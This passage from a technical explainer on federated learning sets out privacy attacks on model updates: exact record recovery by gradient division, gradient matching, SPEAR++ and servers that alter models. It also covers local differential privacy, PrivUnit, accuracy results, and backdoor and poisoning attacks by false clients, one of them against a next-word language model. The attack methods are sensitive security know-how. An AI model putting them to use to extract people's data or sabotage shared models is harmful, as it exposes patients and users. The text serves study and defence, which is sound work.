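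$$\nabla_\theta\, \phi(\langle \theta, x \rangle, y) = c \cdot x$$

for some single number $c$. The gradient is the record itself, multiplied by $c$. Even a server that does not know $c$ learns the proportions between all the entries.

Most models also add a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum. The gradient for the bias is $c$ alone, so dividing one gradient by the other gives the record exactly. Suppose a watch holds the record (72, 1, 0.3), meaning a resting heart rate of 72, a smoker, and a sleep score of 0.3. The watch trains a logistic regression that predicts whether its owner will need hospital treatment, and it sends the weight gradient (−36, −0.5, −0.15) and the bias gradient −0.5. The server computes

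$$\frac{(-36,\; -0.5,\; -0.15)}{-0.5} = (72,\; 1,\; 0.3).$$

The server also learns the outcome from the sign of $c$. In logistic regression, $c$ is the predicted probability minus the true outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a negative $c$ means yes. Here the model had predicted 50%, and the owner did go to hospital.

Neural networks can leak in the same way. A common building block, the ReLU neuron, computes $w \cdot x + b$, passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. A record that leaves the neuron at zero contributes nothing to its gradients. For a record that activates it, the weight gradient is again $c \cdot x$ and the bias gradient is $c$, so

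$$x = \frac{\partial L / \partial w}{\partial L / \partial b},$$

where $L$ is the model's error. The value of $c$ now depends on all the later layers, but the division removes it. This recovers the client's data only if the neuron sits in the first layer. Deeper in the network, it recovers whatever the previous layer passed on.

Clients usually average the gradient over a batch of records, which makes it harder for the server to recover any one of them. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division still returns that record, but if several do, it returns a weighted average of them. For example, if a second record, (60, 0, 0.1), activates the same neuron with the same $c$, the division gives (66, 0.5, 0.2), which matches neither record. The smoking value of 0.5 might make an attacker suspicious, but a heart rate of 66 looks normal.

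### Guessing until the gradient fits

Image networks rarely begin with neurons that each see the whole input, so the division does not apply to them directly. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general attack, gradient matching. The attacker knows the model, because the server sent it out. Starting from a random guess, the attacker computes the gradient that the guess would have produced and keeps adjusting the guess to bring that gradient closer to the client's:

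$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, y),\; g\big).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient that the client sent and $d$ is a measure of distance.

The public code for the 2019 attack targeted small, simple networks. A year later, Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients and added a preference for smooth images, which let them reconstruct larger images from deeper networks. But Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and could become much weaker without them.

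Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested gradient matching on modern networks. Part of their motivation was a Swedish hospital project that ended after the country's privacy regulator warned that model weights might expose patients' data. They assumed an honest-but-curious server but otherwise chose conditions that favored it. In their main tests, the client trained on one image for one step, and the server knew the image's label.

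The tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used whichever of five candidate images was easiest to reconstruct from a network already known to be vulnerable. Each network was then attacked 30 times from different starting points, with the attack tuned along the way. Of five modern classifiers, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, limited to coarse shapes and colours. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T leaked faint traces of overall colour. The reconstructions from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were almost entirely noise. Adding a second image to the update reduced the Swin-T reconstruction to noise as well.

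Three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) also resisted the attack when the client trained them in the usual way. To find out why, Valadi and colleagues followed a straight path from random noise to the true image. At points along the path, they compared a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length to see which most improved the match between gradients. For the detectors, the best random step improved the match more than the step towards the image in 88% to 97% of the comparisons. The gradient match therefore gives an attacker who starts from noise almost no guidance towards the true image. Two of the classifiers resisted for a different reason. The match did improve towards the true image, but the attack still arrived at a different one, probably because many images fit the gradient about equally well.

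These failures can depend on small details of design. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-18, an older image network, that had the same depth and size but differed in whether they rescaled their signals before or after each filtering step. The version that rescaled first leaked recognisable images, even from batches of 16. The other did not, but it began to leak when the client used fixed values for the rescaling instead of computing them from its current data. A company therefore can't assume that its network is safe because a similar one resisted an attack.

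The results also do not cover every curious server. Valadi and colleagues attacked a single target in each setting and excluded attackers who use a pretrained model as a guide to what images usually look like. They cite earlier work in which such an attack reconstructed full-size photographs from the same broad family of networks as ViT-B/16. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution pictures, much like the setups they found vulnerable. They did not test whether a server could learn something about the person in a photograph without reconstructing it, which may be possible.

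### Exact recovery by a server that follows the rules

*SPEAR++* (2025) presents an attack on networks of fully connected ReLU layers, in which every neuron receives every input value. The server only observes. The weight gradient of the first layer is a table of numbers that one can write as a product of two smaller tables,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\, X^{\top},$$

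where $X$ holds the client's records and $\partial L/\partial Z$ holds the value of $c$ for every neuron and record. Standard algebra can split the gradient into two tables of the right size, but there are infinitely many ways of doing so. ReLU supplies the missing clue. Each record leaves roughly half the neurons inactive, so about half the entries in the true $\partial L/\partial Z$ are zero, whereas a wrong split would hardly ever contain so many zeros. The attack searches for the split that does.

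The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A batch counted as recovered if the copies were practically perfect. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the attack recovered all 100 test batches of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 images, and no batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 150. The attack also worked when clients trained for longer before sending their update. After 15 passes over 150 images, the server obtained good copies, though not always pixel-perfect ones, from 92% of the batches.

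SPEAR++ requires each record to contain at least as many numbers as there are records in the batch. Photographs meet this requirement, but three-number health records in a large batch do not. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this requirement. The attack looks for a neuron that only one record activates and recovers that record by division. Because the server knows the model, it can then calculate what the record and its label contributed to every other neuron and subtract that contribution. This may leave another neuron with only one remaining record, which the server can recover in the same way. In the earlier example, a server that had already found (72, 1, 0.3) elsewhere could subtract it from the mixture and be left with (60, 0, 0.1).

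On an honestly trained network, this attack recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, and every record in a batch of 64 tabular records. It also recovered their labels and checked each recovered record against the bias gradients, so the attacker could tell which recoveries were right without the original data.

These results are compatible with the failures that Valadi and colleagues found, because the networks differ. Exact recovery of the raw data requires a first layer that is fully connected and uses ReLU. Modern photo classifiers do not start with such a layer, but fully connected networks are common for tabular data. A company that trains on heart rates and sleeping hours may therefore face a greater risk than one that trains a photo classifier.

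Attacks on text differ from attacks on images because the attacker can choose from a finite list of words. According to *SPEAR++*, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used this to recover text from language-model gradients by ruling out word sequences that did not fit. The image results are therefore little reassurance to a keyboard maker.

### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can choose the model's weights so that neurons isolate individual records, instead of relying on this to happen by chance.

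Suppose a client holds many health records, and the server sends a model whose first-layer neurons respond only to heart rate. One neuron activates above 75 and its neighbour above 70, so every record that activates the first also activates the second. If (72, 1, 0.3) is the only record between the two thresholds, subtracting the first neuron's gradients from the second's cancels the contributions of all the other records. Dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients then recovers the record. This works only if the server sets the later layers so that each record that activates both neurons contributes to their gradients equally, or in a ratio the server knows.

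Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *No More Guessing*. The attack replaces heart rate with a randomly weighted sum of all the entries in a record and uses 1,000 neurons to set 1,000 thresholds at once. The server ignores any empty slice between two thresholds from then on, and in the next round it divides more finely any slice that may contain several records.

The server's harder task is knowing when it has isolated a single record, because a mixture of two census records can look just like a third person's. To check, it changes the last layer's weights at random between rounds, which changes how much each record counts in a mixture. The numbers a slice produces stay in the same proportions from round to round if it contains one record, and the proportions change if it contains two. Diana and colleagues prove that a mixture passes this test with probability zero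 if the records are linearly independent and some technical conditions hold, so passing it certifies that a recovered record is genuine.

In the main experiment, a client used all 2,048 of its records from a census dataset of Californians' incomes to compute each update. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and certified them all by round 12, with no false records. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones after four rounds, and the attacker could not tell them apart. The new attack also recovered every record in a client's house-sales data within 11 rounds and every image in a CIFAR-10 test after 12. On smartphone motion data, with 561 numbers per record, rounding errors prevented complete recovery.

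Ordinary federated training, in which clients take several steps before sending an update, made the attack less accurate. Over 30 rounds, the server recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 income records, depending on the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The certificate also became less reliable, and in the worst case about 180 of nearly 1,000 reconstructed records were false.

The attack needs the same client to return about a dozen times with the same data. Hospitals that train a model together would do that, but a phone in a pool of millions might take part only once. This is limited reassurance, because a malicious server also has some influence over which phones take part. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's method has an active version that needs only one round. It recovered 98% of the records in batches of 300, mainly by adjusting the first layer's biases, without extra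 data to guide it.

### Can the client notice?

An altered model leaves traces that a client could look for. Some early attacks added layers to the network, which is easy to notice because clients know what the network should look like. Others set most of the last layer to zero or built unusual patterns into the weights. Later attacks kept the network's structure intact and were reportedly much harder to spot. Some train the model to leak instead of setting its weights by hand.

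Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined four of these stealthier attacks and designed checks that a client can run without changing the training protocol. The checks look for weights that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce, and for odd behaviour in the model's error and gradients when the client trains it. Carletti and colleagues report that clients could detect the attacks effectively in a range of setups. Each client needs to know the network's structure and keep the model it trained the last time it took part, so a new client would have no earlier model for comparison.

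The later attack by Diana and colleagues was not among the four. It gives every neuron in the first layer identical weights, which honest training would almost never produce, so a check for improbable weights should catch it. Diana and colleagues assume that clients don't check. They note that the server can give the later layers realistic-looking weights, but that would not disguise the first layer.

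A more basic difficulty is that the company running the server often writes the check, as it does the randomiser. Such a check could protect users from an intruder who has taken over the server, or from a rogue employee without access to the app, but it would do much less against the company itself. Inspecting the model also cannot reveal an honest-but-curious server, because such a server sends out the correct model.

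### What noise on the device blocks

Strict local differential privacy covers all these attacks, including the ones with altered models, because its guarantee holds for any two updates, whatever model produced them. The strength of the guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$, as the watch's update illustrates.

Before adding noise, a device has to cap the length of its update, because no fixed amount of noise could hide updates of unlimited size. The watch's four numbers form a vector of length 36, and scaling it to length 1 shrinks the bias gradient from −0.5 to −0.014. If the watch then adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise for $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta$ of one in 100,000, the noise on each number needs a standard deviation of about 2.2. That is about 150 times the size of the bias gradient, so the division returns meaningless values. The server can't reliably infer even the hospital outcome.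 The opposite outcome would have reversed the sign of the whole update, and the best guess between the two signs is wrong 32% of the time.

With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead, the division still works badly because the noise is nearly as large as the bias gradient. A typical error could put the heart rate anywhere from about 40 to 250. But the noise barely changes the largest entry, so the server can use its sign to infer the outcome almost without error. Someone who tested only whether the server could reconstruct the record would miss this leak and conclude that the defence had worked. The formal $\varepsilon$ is about 20,000.

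Few experiments report an $\varepsilon$, but Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. They used Geiping's 2020 attack on small image networks to try to recover 50 images, each from an update based on that image alone, and scored the results by structural similarity, on which an identical copy scores 1. Three kinds of noise at $\varepsilon = 4$ made the reconstructions unrecognisable. The score fell from 0.89 to between 0.19 and 0.30 for handwritten characters, and from 0.64 to about 0.27 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

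This is good evidence that noise at $\varepsilon = 4$ stops that attack, even when the update is computed from a single image. It is weaker evidence about local privacy in the strict sense, because Guo and colleagues took methods designed for central privacy and applied the noise before the server combined the updates. Applying the noise earlier does not automatically make the central $\varepsilon$ a bound on each message.

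Geiping's attack was also not designed to handle noise, but some newer attacks are. In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. They report better reconstructions from noisy gradients than earlier attacks. No such tool can break the formal privacy limit, but that limit permits a lot of leakage when $\varepsilon$ is large.

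Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, show how much the choice of attack matters. They ran five attacks against two levels of Gaussian noise, on a version of ResNet-18 that they chose partly because it is easy to attack. The strongest attack on unprotected updates was CI-Net, which uses a neural network to generate the candidate images. Its average similarity scores were:

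| Images | No noise | Noise scale 0.001 | Noise scale 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the smaller amount of noise cut the original 2019 attack's score from 0.38 to 0.10, but CI-Net still produced nearly perfect copies. Anyone who tested only the older attack would have concluded that the noise worked.

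Ren and Zhang give the noise scale but no $\varepsilon$. If the noise is proportional to the cap on the update's length, as in their theorems, the local $\varepsilon$ for one message is about 2 million at the smaller noise scale and 125,000 at the larger. Noise with almost no formal privacy guarantee therefore still ruined most of CI-Net's pictures. This result doesn't follow from Bhowmick and colleagues' bound, which places no limit on the reconstruction of pictures of this size at such values of $\varepsilon$. The noise protected against the attacks that Ren and Zhang tried, but a better attack might overcome it.

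SPEAR++ can also work when the updates contain some noise. With updates capped at length 2 and noise of 0.0001 on each number, it still recovered good copies from 75% of batches of 20 images. Two capped updates can differ by 40,000 times that noise, which puts the local $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds of millions. The result shows that adding a little noise may not be enough to protect the images, but it does not show whether SPEAR++ would work at $\varepsilon = 4$, or even at $\varepsilon = 100$.

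There is even less evidence about malicious servers. Diana and colleagues did not test their attack against noise, and they describe the effect of privacy protections on such attacks as largely unexplored. Their method relies on near-perfect cancellation, and rounding errors alone spoiled part of it, so fairly light noise would probably stop it in its present form. A server that expected noise could design the model differently, for example so that a single yes-or-no fact reverses the whole update, as the hospital outcome did. It could also request repeated updates from the same client, since twelve replies at $\varepsilon = 4$ add up to a bound of 48.

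## Accuracy experiments: how well models learn from obfuscated data

The noise that hides a client's update also makes training harder. In 2018 experiments by Bhowmick and colleagues, neural networks with millions of parameters came close to the accuracy of ordinary federated learning, but only when each message had an $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds or thousands. In later experiments with single-digit $\varepsilon$, either the models lost a good deal of accuracy or the $\varepsilon$ applied to only part of a person's contribution, such as one record or one number in the update.

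### How PrivUnit works

Bhowmick and colleagues designed PrivUnit, a randomiser for whole updates. An update with $d$ numbers is an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. The phone splits it into a length $r$ and a direction $u$, an arrow of length 1, and randomises the two separately.

In two dimensions the method is close to the coin described earlier. Suppose the true direction is north. With probability 3/4 the phone picks a random direction from the northern half of the compass, and otherwise from the southern half. Any given northern direction is three times as likely as any southern one, so $\varepsilon = \log 3$. The picks average to an arrow that points north but is only $1/\pi$ long, because most picks miss north by a wide margin and some point south. The phone multiplies its pick by $\pi$ to correct for this.

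In general, the phone draws a direction $V$ from a cap around the true one or from the rest of the sphere:

$$V \sim \begin{cases} \text{uniform on } \{v : \langle v, u\rangle \ge \gamma\} & \text{with probability } p,\\ \text{uniform on } \{v : \langle v, u\rangle < \gamma\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and $\gamma$ sets how narrow the cap is. The phone then computes $Z = V/m$, where $m$ is the average cosine between $V$ and $u$. This makes $Z$ equal to $u$ on average. If $q$ is the share of the sphere outside the cap, a direction inside the cap is more likely than one outside it by a factor of

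$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q},$$

and this factor must not exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$. A narrow cap gives a more accurate message but makes $q$ larger, and so uses up more of the privacy budget.

With millions of dimensions, even a large $\varepsilon$ leaves each message nearly at a right angle to the true direction. One of the 2018 experiments used a network with 3.3 million parameters. At $\varepsilon = 100$ for the direction, the cap included every direction within 89.6 degrees of the true one. In so many dimensions, almost all directions lie even closer to a right angle, so the cap covered less than one part in $10^{42}$ of the sphere. The correction for bias then stretched each message to about 180 times the length of the true direction. Averaging 200 messages still leaves noise about 13 times as long as the true direction, or about 4 times as long at $\varepsilon = 500$. A model can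 still learn because the noise points in a new direction each round and partly cancels, while the true updates keep pointing in similar directions.

To randomise the length, the phone cuts $r$ off at a fixed maximum and rounds it to one of $k+1$ evenly spaced levels. It reports that level with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+k)$ and a random other level the rest of the time, and again corrects for bias. The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the values for direction and length. In the neural-network experiments, the length had an $\varepsilon$ of 10. With the 30 levels used for handwritten digits, the phone reports the right level 99.9% of the time. The length is therefore barely protected, and it may reveal how well the model fitted this person's data, since a long update usually means a poor fit. The benefit is that a phone with a small update sends a small message, so the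 noise shrinks when updates are small.

### Compared with ordinary noise

Adding Laplace noise to every number in the update, the obvious alternative, works badly in high dimensions because the noise must scale with the largest possible sum of absolute differences between the numbers in two updates. Two unit vectors in a million dimensions are at most 2 apart in Euclidean distance, but that sum can reach 2,000. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the Laplace noise has a length of about 28,000, whereas a PrivUnit message with the 2018 settings has a length of about 100. The squared error of Laplace noise grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, while PrivUnit's grows as $d/\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ is above 1, which matches the lower bound described earlier.

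Gaussian noise comes much closer to matching PrivUnit. It needs the small failure allowance $\delta$, and with $\delta$ at one in 100,000, its total length in the same example is about 190. PrivUnit therefore has a modest advantage over the noise that most later experiments use. Another reason Bhowmick and colleagues avoided Gaussian noise is that a guarantee with a $\delta$ can't rule out a reconstruction for every possible message.

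Later work showed that improving this kind of randomiser further would gain little. Asi, Feldman and Talwar proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) that PrivUnit, with the best choice of $p$ and $\gamma$, has the lowest error of any locally private method whose estimates are right on average. Their proof needed the exact privacy condition above, whereas the 2018 paper used approximations that may not be tight.

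The 2018 settings added more noise than necessary. At $\varepsilon = 100$, Bhowmick and colleagues allocated 1% of the direction's budget to $p$, which made it 0.73, so more than a quarter of messages came from outside the cap. With the exact condition and 5% of the budget, $p$ would exceed 0.99 and the squared noise would fall by over 40%, about as much as it would with 80% more clients.

Asi and colleagues also introduced PrivUnitG, which replaces the sphere with a normal distribution that is easier to work with. According to *Exact Optimality of Communication-Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Distributed Mean Estimation* (2023), it performs better than PrivUnit in practice because its parameters are easier to optimise. That paper aimed to send fewer bits, and one set of its tests used up to 10,000 users with up to 1,000 numbers each, far fewer numbers than a neural network has. *Fast Optimal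 Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (2023) aimed to make the computation faster. Larger gains in accuracy would have to come from more clients, smaller updates, or methods that exploit some structure in the updates.

### The 2018 experiments

Bhowmick and colleagues first simulated a logistic regression with $d = 500$ parameters. Each of 100,000 simulated people contributed one randomised gradient, and the researchers ran the experiment 50 times. The fitted model did essentially no better than random guessing unless $\varepsilon$ was at least $d/8$, or about 63. Changing the step size did not help.

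This was a very hard problem even without privacy. The inputs were random directions in 500 dimensions and the signal was weak, so a perfect model would have predicted the outcome correctly only about 54% of the time. The paper reports similar patterns for other dimensions, sample sizes and signal strengths. Still, $d/8$ describes this simulation and is not a general threshold. By that rule, a network with a million parameters would need an $\varepsilon$ of 125,000, but the networks in the paper learned with a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

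The other four experiments trained neural networks on real data, divided among simulated clients:

| Task | Parameters | Clients per round | $\varepsilon$ for direction | Rounds | Central $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.3 million | 200, with 100 images each | 50 to 500 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.1 million | 75, with 500 images each | 100 to 5,000 | 200 | 1.76 |
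| Flickr photographs | 1.3 million | 100, with 128 images each | 50 to 5,000 | not stated | not stated |
| Next word in Reddit comments | 13.4 million | 200, with 1,000 sentences each | 100 to 10,000 | 200 | 3 |

The first two networks started from random parameters. For Flickr, the researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only two of its layers to sort photographs into 100 classes. For Reddit, they trained a language model on all of Wikipedia, which gave it an accuracy of about 15.5% on Reddit comments, and then continued training with the private updates. A company with a decent public model would probably do something similar, since private data would then be needed only to adjust the model.

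The paper describes accuracy as "nearly comparable" with that of ordinary federated learning for large values of $\varepsilon$. It reports substantial losses for smaller values, even though the randomiser is close to the best possible. It plots the differences from the non-private model but gives no figures in the text for the accuracy lost at a particular $\varepsilon$.

The local $\varepsilon$ covers a simulated client's entire update, which is the right unit for a phone, but only for a single round. At $\varepsilon = 500$, the guarantee is also weak by the paper's own standard. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the reconstruction bound at this $\varepsilon$ rules out only close copies, and only for an attacker who doesn't know what digits look like.

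The central $\varepsilon$ values in the table are for a hypothetical deployment with ten million users. Bhowmick and colleagues simulated at most 200 clients per round and added less noise than their theory required for that number. They calculated $\varepsilon$ as if each round had included more clients, reasoning that larger rounds hardly change accuracy.

These experiments show that large models can learn from messages that are individually almost all noise. However, the values of $\varepsilon$ that worked were far too large to give a local guarantee that would satisfy someone who distrusts the server.

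### Local and central noise compared in 2022

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, a 2022 paper from the NDSS security conference, was the main head-to-head comparison for several years. In it, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro measured how each kind of noise affected accuracy and three attacks.

In their local version, each client caps the influence of each of its records and adds Gaussian noise at every training step. This protects single records, so it is "local" in the looser sense discussed earlier. In their central version, the server caps each client's update and adds noise to the total, which protects a client's whole contribution. The same $\varepsilon$ is therefore a weaker guarantee in the local version.

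One attack was a backdoor. A false client trains the shared model to make a chosen mistake, such as reading any digit with one white corner pixel as a zero, and inflates its update so that the mistake survives averaging. The table below shows the results after 300 rounds with one attacker in each round. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on the model's real task and the second is the backdoor's success rate.

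| Task | No defence | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 92% / 88% | 62% / 10% ($\varepsilon = 3$) | 78% / 6% ($\varepsilon = 3$) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% / 90% | 67% / 10% ($\varepsilon = 2.5$) | 78% / 8% ($\varepsilon = 2.8$) |
| Next word in Reddit comments | 19% / 78–83% | 15% / 43–55% ($\varepsilon = 1.7$) | 16% / 39–50% ($\varepsilon = 1.2$) |
| Mood of tweets | 80% / 95% | 58% / 20% ($\varepsilon = 1.9$) | 55% / 15% ($\varepsilon = 2.2$) |

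The paper also gives the first local accuracy as 69% in one place. On digits and photographs, models stayed more accurate with central noise, even though it gave stronger protection. Neither kind of noise worked well on tweets, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, so an accuracy of 55% or 58% is little better than guessing.

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise stop backdoors better than earlier defences, but their digit results qualify this. When the server capped the length of each update at 3 without adding noise, the backdoor's success fell to 7% and accuracy stayed at about 90%. The comparison in their summary uses a looser cap of 5, which let the backdoor succeed 37% of the time. On digits, the tighter cap worked about as well as local noise, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, the backdoor succeeded more often with the caps they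 tried than with noise.

In the second attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a client's training data. Random guessing is right half the time. Four clients trained a model on images from 100 classes. A malicious server that isolated one client was right 91% of the time without noise and 53% of the time with local noise at $\varepsilon = 8.6$. The noise also lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 68%. On a dataset of shopping records, local noise lowered the attack's accuracy from 82% to 62% and the model's from 84% to 65%. Central noise protected about equally well against other clients, but not against the server.

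An $\varepsilon$ of 8.6 formally allows an attacker to be right more than 99% of the time. The attack was right much less often, but it was designed for updates without noise, and a better attack might succeed more often.

Neither kind of noise stopped property inference, in which the attacker looks for a trait common to a client's data. Between 5 and 30 clients trained a model over 300 rounds to tell men from women in photographs, while the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in one client's pictures. Local noise at $\varepsilon = 10.7$ made no real difference, as expected, since its guarantee covers single photographs. Central noise should hide a client's whole contribution, but with ten clients and $\varepsilon = 4.7$ the model was right only 57% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 8.1$ the model reached 83% accuracy, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%.

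The central version failed here, but it might work with thousands of clients, because it could add the same noise to a much larger total. Strict local privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ would also limit this attack, but Naseri and colleagues did not test that.

### Results from 2025

More recent figures come from Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. They trained image classifiers with 20 clients. Every client took part in every round, and all held similar mixtures of images. They mainly studied sabotage, but also measured accuracy without it. LDPSGD is their name for the local method that Naseri and colleagues used. PrivateFL adds a layer to each client's model that adapts to that client's data and never leaves the device. In LDP-FL, each client replaces every weight in its model with one of two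 permitted values, much as in Duchi's mechanism.

| Method | What $\varepsilon$ covers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD | One record, over 100 rounds | 94.8% ($\varepsilon = 13$) | 77.6% ($\varepsilon = 13$) | 63.3% ($\varepsilon = 85$) |
| PrivateFL | One record, over 100 rounds | 94.9% ($\varepsilon = 13$) | 77.8% ($\varepsilon = 13$) | 63.0% ($\varepsilon = 85$) |
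| LDP-FL | One weight, in one round | 88.7% ($\varepsilon = 0.75$) | 81.1% ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 78.3% ($\varepsilon = 2.5$) |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 figures are for ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks tested. LDP-FL ran for 50 rounds on the first two datasets and 100 on the third.

LDP-FL achieves better accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a much smaller $\varepsilon$, but its $\varepsilon$ of 2.5 applies to each weight separately. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so by simple composition the bound for one whole message is about 28 million. The LDP-FL paper proposes shuffling the weights to limit this accumulation, but the $\varepsilon$ of 2.5 is still not a guarantee for a person or even for one of that person's photographs.

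The LDPSGD result is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper. Naseri and colleagues reported 67% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2.5$, using the same type of network and the same basic method. Wang and colleagues reached only 63% at $\varepsilon = 85$, although each of their clients had about five times as many images. The two teams may have counted $\varepsilon$ over rounds differently. Either way, the 2022 accuracies at small $\varepsilon$ look too high.

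### Statistics about journeys

Some uses of phone data need only counts, not a neural network. For example, researchers use phone locations to estimate how many people travel between places. *Impact of federated data with local differential privacy for human mobility modeling* (Gibbs, Musolesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates phones whose movements follow real travel patterns in the United States. It compares the resulting travel maps under local privacy, central privacy and k-anonymity, which requires each published figure to cover at least $k$ people.

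The noise needed to protect each phone limited the local version. The usefulness of its maps depended heavily on the size of the areas and the length of the periods over which the researchers added up journeys.

The earlier count of a million phones at $\varepsilon = 1$, with its standard error of about 960, shows why. If 50,000 people travelled between two cities, that error is about 2%, provided each phone uses its whole privacy budget on this one journey. If a planner splits the same flow into 100 pairs of neighbourhoods with 500 travellers each, the error is larger than the count for every pair, so the estimates are useless. A trusted server could publish the finer map with an error of one or two people per pair. Local privacy might therefore serve someone who wants to know how travel between states changed over a month, but probably not someone planning a bus route.

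### Why false clients do more damage

Local noise also makes sabotage easier, because the server has to scale up the reports it receives. In randomised response at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each extra "yes" raises the corrected count by about 20 people. An honest user with the feature adds only one on average, because their phone gives the false answer nearly half the time. A malicious client can skip the randomisation and always send "yes", which adds the full 20 compared with sending "no". The server can't reject the message, because honest phones send the same one. According to Naseri and colleagues, Cheu, Smith and Ullman examined how much manipulation local protocols allow for various tasks.

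The effect is much larger with PrivUnit. In the MNIST experiment at $\varepsilon = 100$, every message was about 180 times as long as the true update, and almost all of it was noise. A false client can send a message of the same length in any direction it chooses. That message counts for as much as 180 honest clients whose updates all agree, and each round had only 200 clients.

Capping the length of messages, which worked against backdoors on digits, does not help here because honest messages are as long as false ones. Comparing their directions may work better, because honest messages are nearly at right angles to one another and several false clients that sent the same message would stand out. A larger $\varepsilon$ also reduces the problem. At $\varepsilon = 500$, a false client has as much influence as about 58 honest ones.

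Naseri and colleagues found a version of this. Local noise weakened backdoors when the attackers added it too, but an attacker who controls a phone has no reason to add it. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, accuracy on digits also fell from about 96% to 76%.

Wang and colleagues tested attackers who want to ruin the model. Their basic attack reverses the training goal, so false clients look for changes that make the model worse. Two of the 20 clients were false. On MNIST with LDPSGD, the error rate rose from 5% to 85%, even though the false clients added all the required noise. Sending random messages raised it to only 31%. In a stronger version of the attack, the false clients also estimate what the honest clients will send and compensate for it. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised the error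 rate from 37% to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

Servers can defend against attacks by discarding suspicious messages. Multi-Krum keeps the messages closest to the others, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate before averaging. Both worked fairly well against simple attacks. On Fashion-MNIST with LDPSGD and 15% false clients, the basic attack raised the error rate from about 22% to 31% under Multi-Krum.

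But Wang and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks that stay just within what each defence accepts. With 15% false clients, these attacks pushed the error rate above 60% under Multi-Krum for both LDPSGD and PrivateFL. LDP-FL was more resistant on the two simpler datasets, where the attacks needed 20% to 25% false clients. The adaptive attacks rely on the strong assumption that the attackers have intercepted the honest clients' messages.

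Stronger privacy generally made the attacks easier. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, LDPSGD and PrivateFL failed with only 5% to 10% false clients, even when the server used one of the defences. LDP-FL also became more fragile as $\varepsilon$ fell. In one case its model was stable at $\varepsilon = 0.674$ and collapsed at 0.673. The noise differs by only about 0.1% between those settings, so the collapse probably reflects an unstable training run more than a precise limit on privacy.

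These results are more worrying for a group of hospitals than for a phone keyboard. If 20 hospitals all take part in every round, an attacker needs to control only two of them to make up 10% of the clients each time, whereas reaching 10% of ten million phone users would take a million phones. The study did not run the same attacks without noise, and ordinary federated learning is vulnerable to sabotage too, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the damage local privacy causes.

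Local differential privacy makes such damage harder to repair. Wang and colleagues point out that honest clients use up their privacy budgets during a failed run, so the server can't easily restart training with them.

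## Incident records: break-ins, insiders and court orders

Local noise reduces accuracy and gives saboteurs more influence, so the case for it depends on the harm it would prevent. Bhowmick and colleagues expected it to reduce what a company could lose to hackers, since unprotected data would never leave the device. Their claim combines two measures, which are to stop collecting raw data and to add noise to whatever is still collected. In most of the incidents below, the first measure would have helped more than the second. Noise would have helped where a company still wanted a message from every user, if $\varepsilon$ was small. Neither measure would have protected the 150 million MyFitnessPal accounts that thieves copied in 2018.

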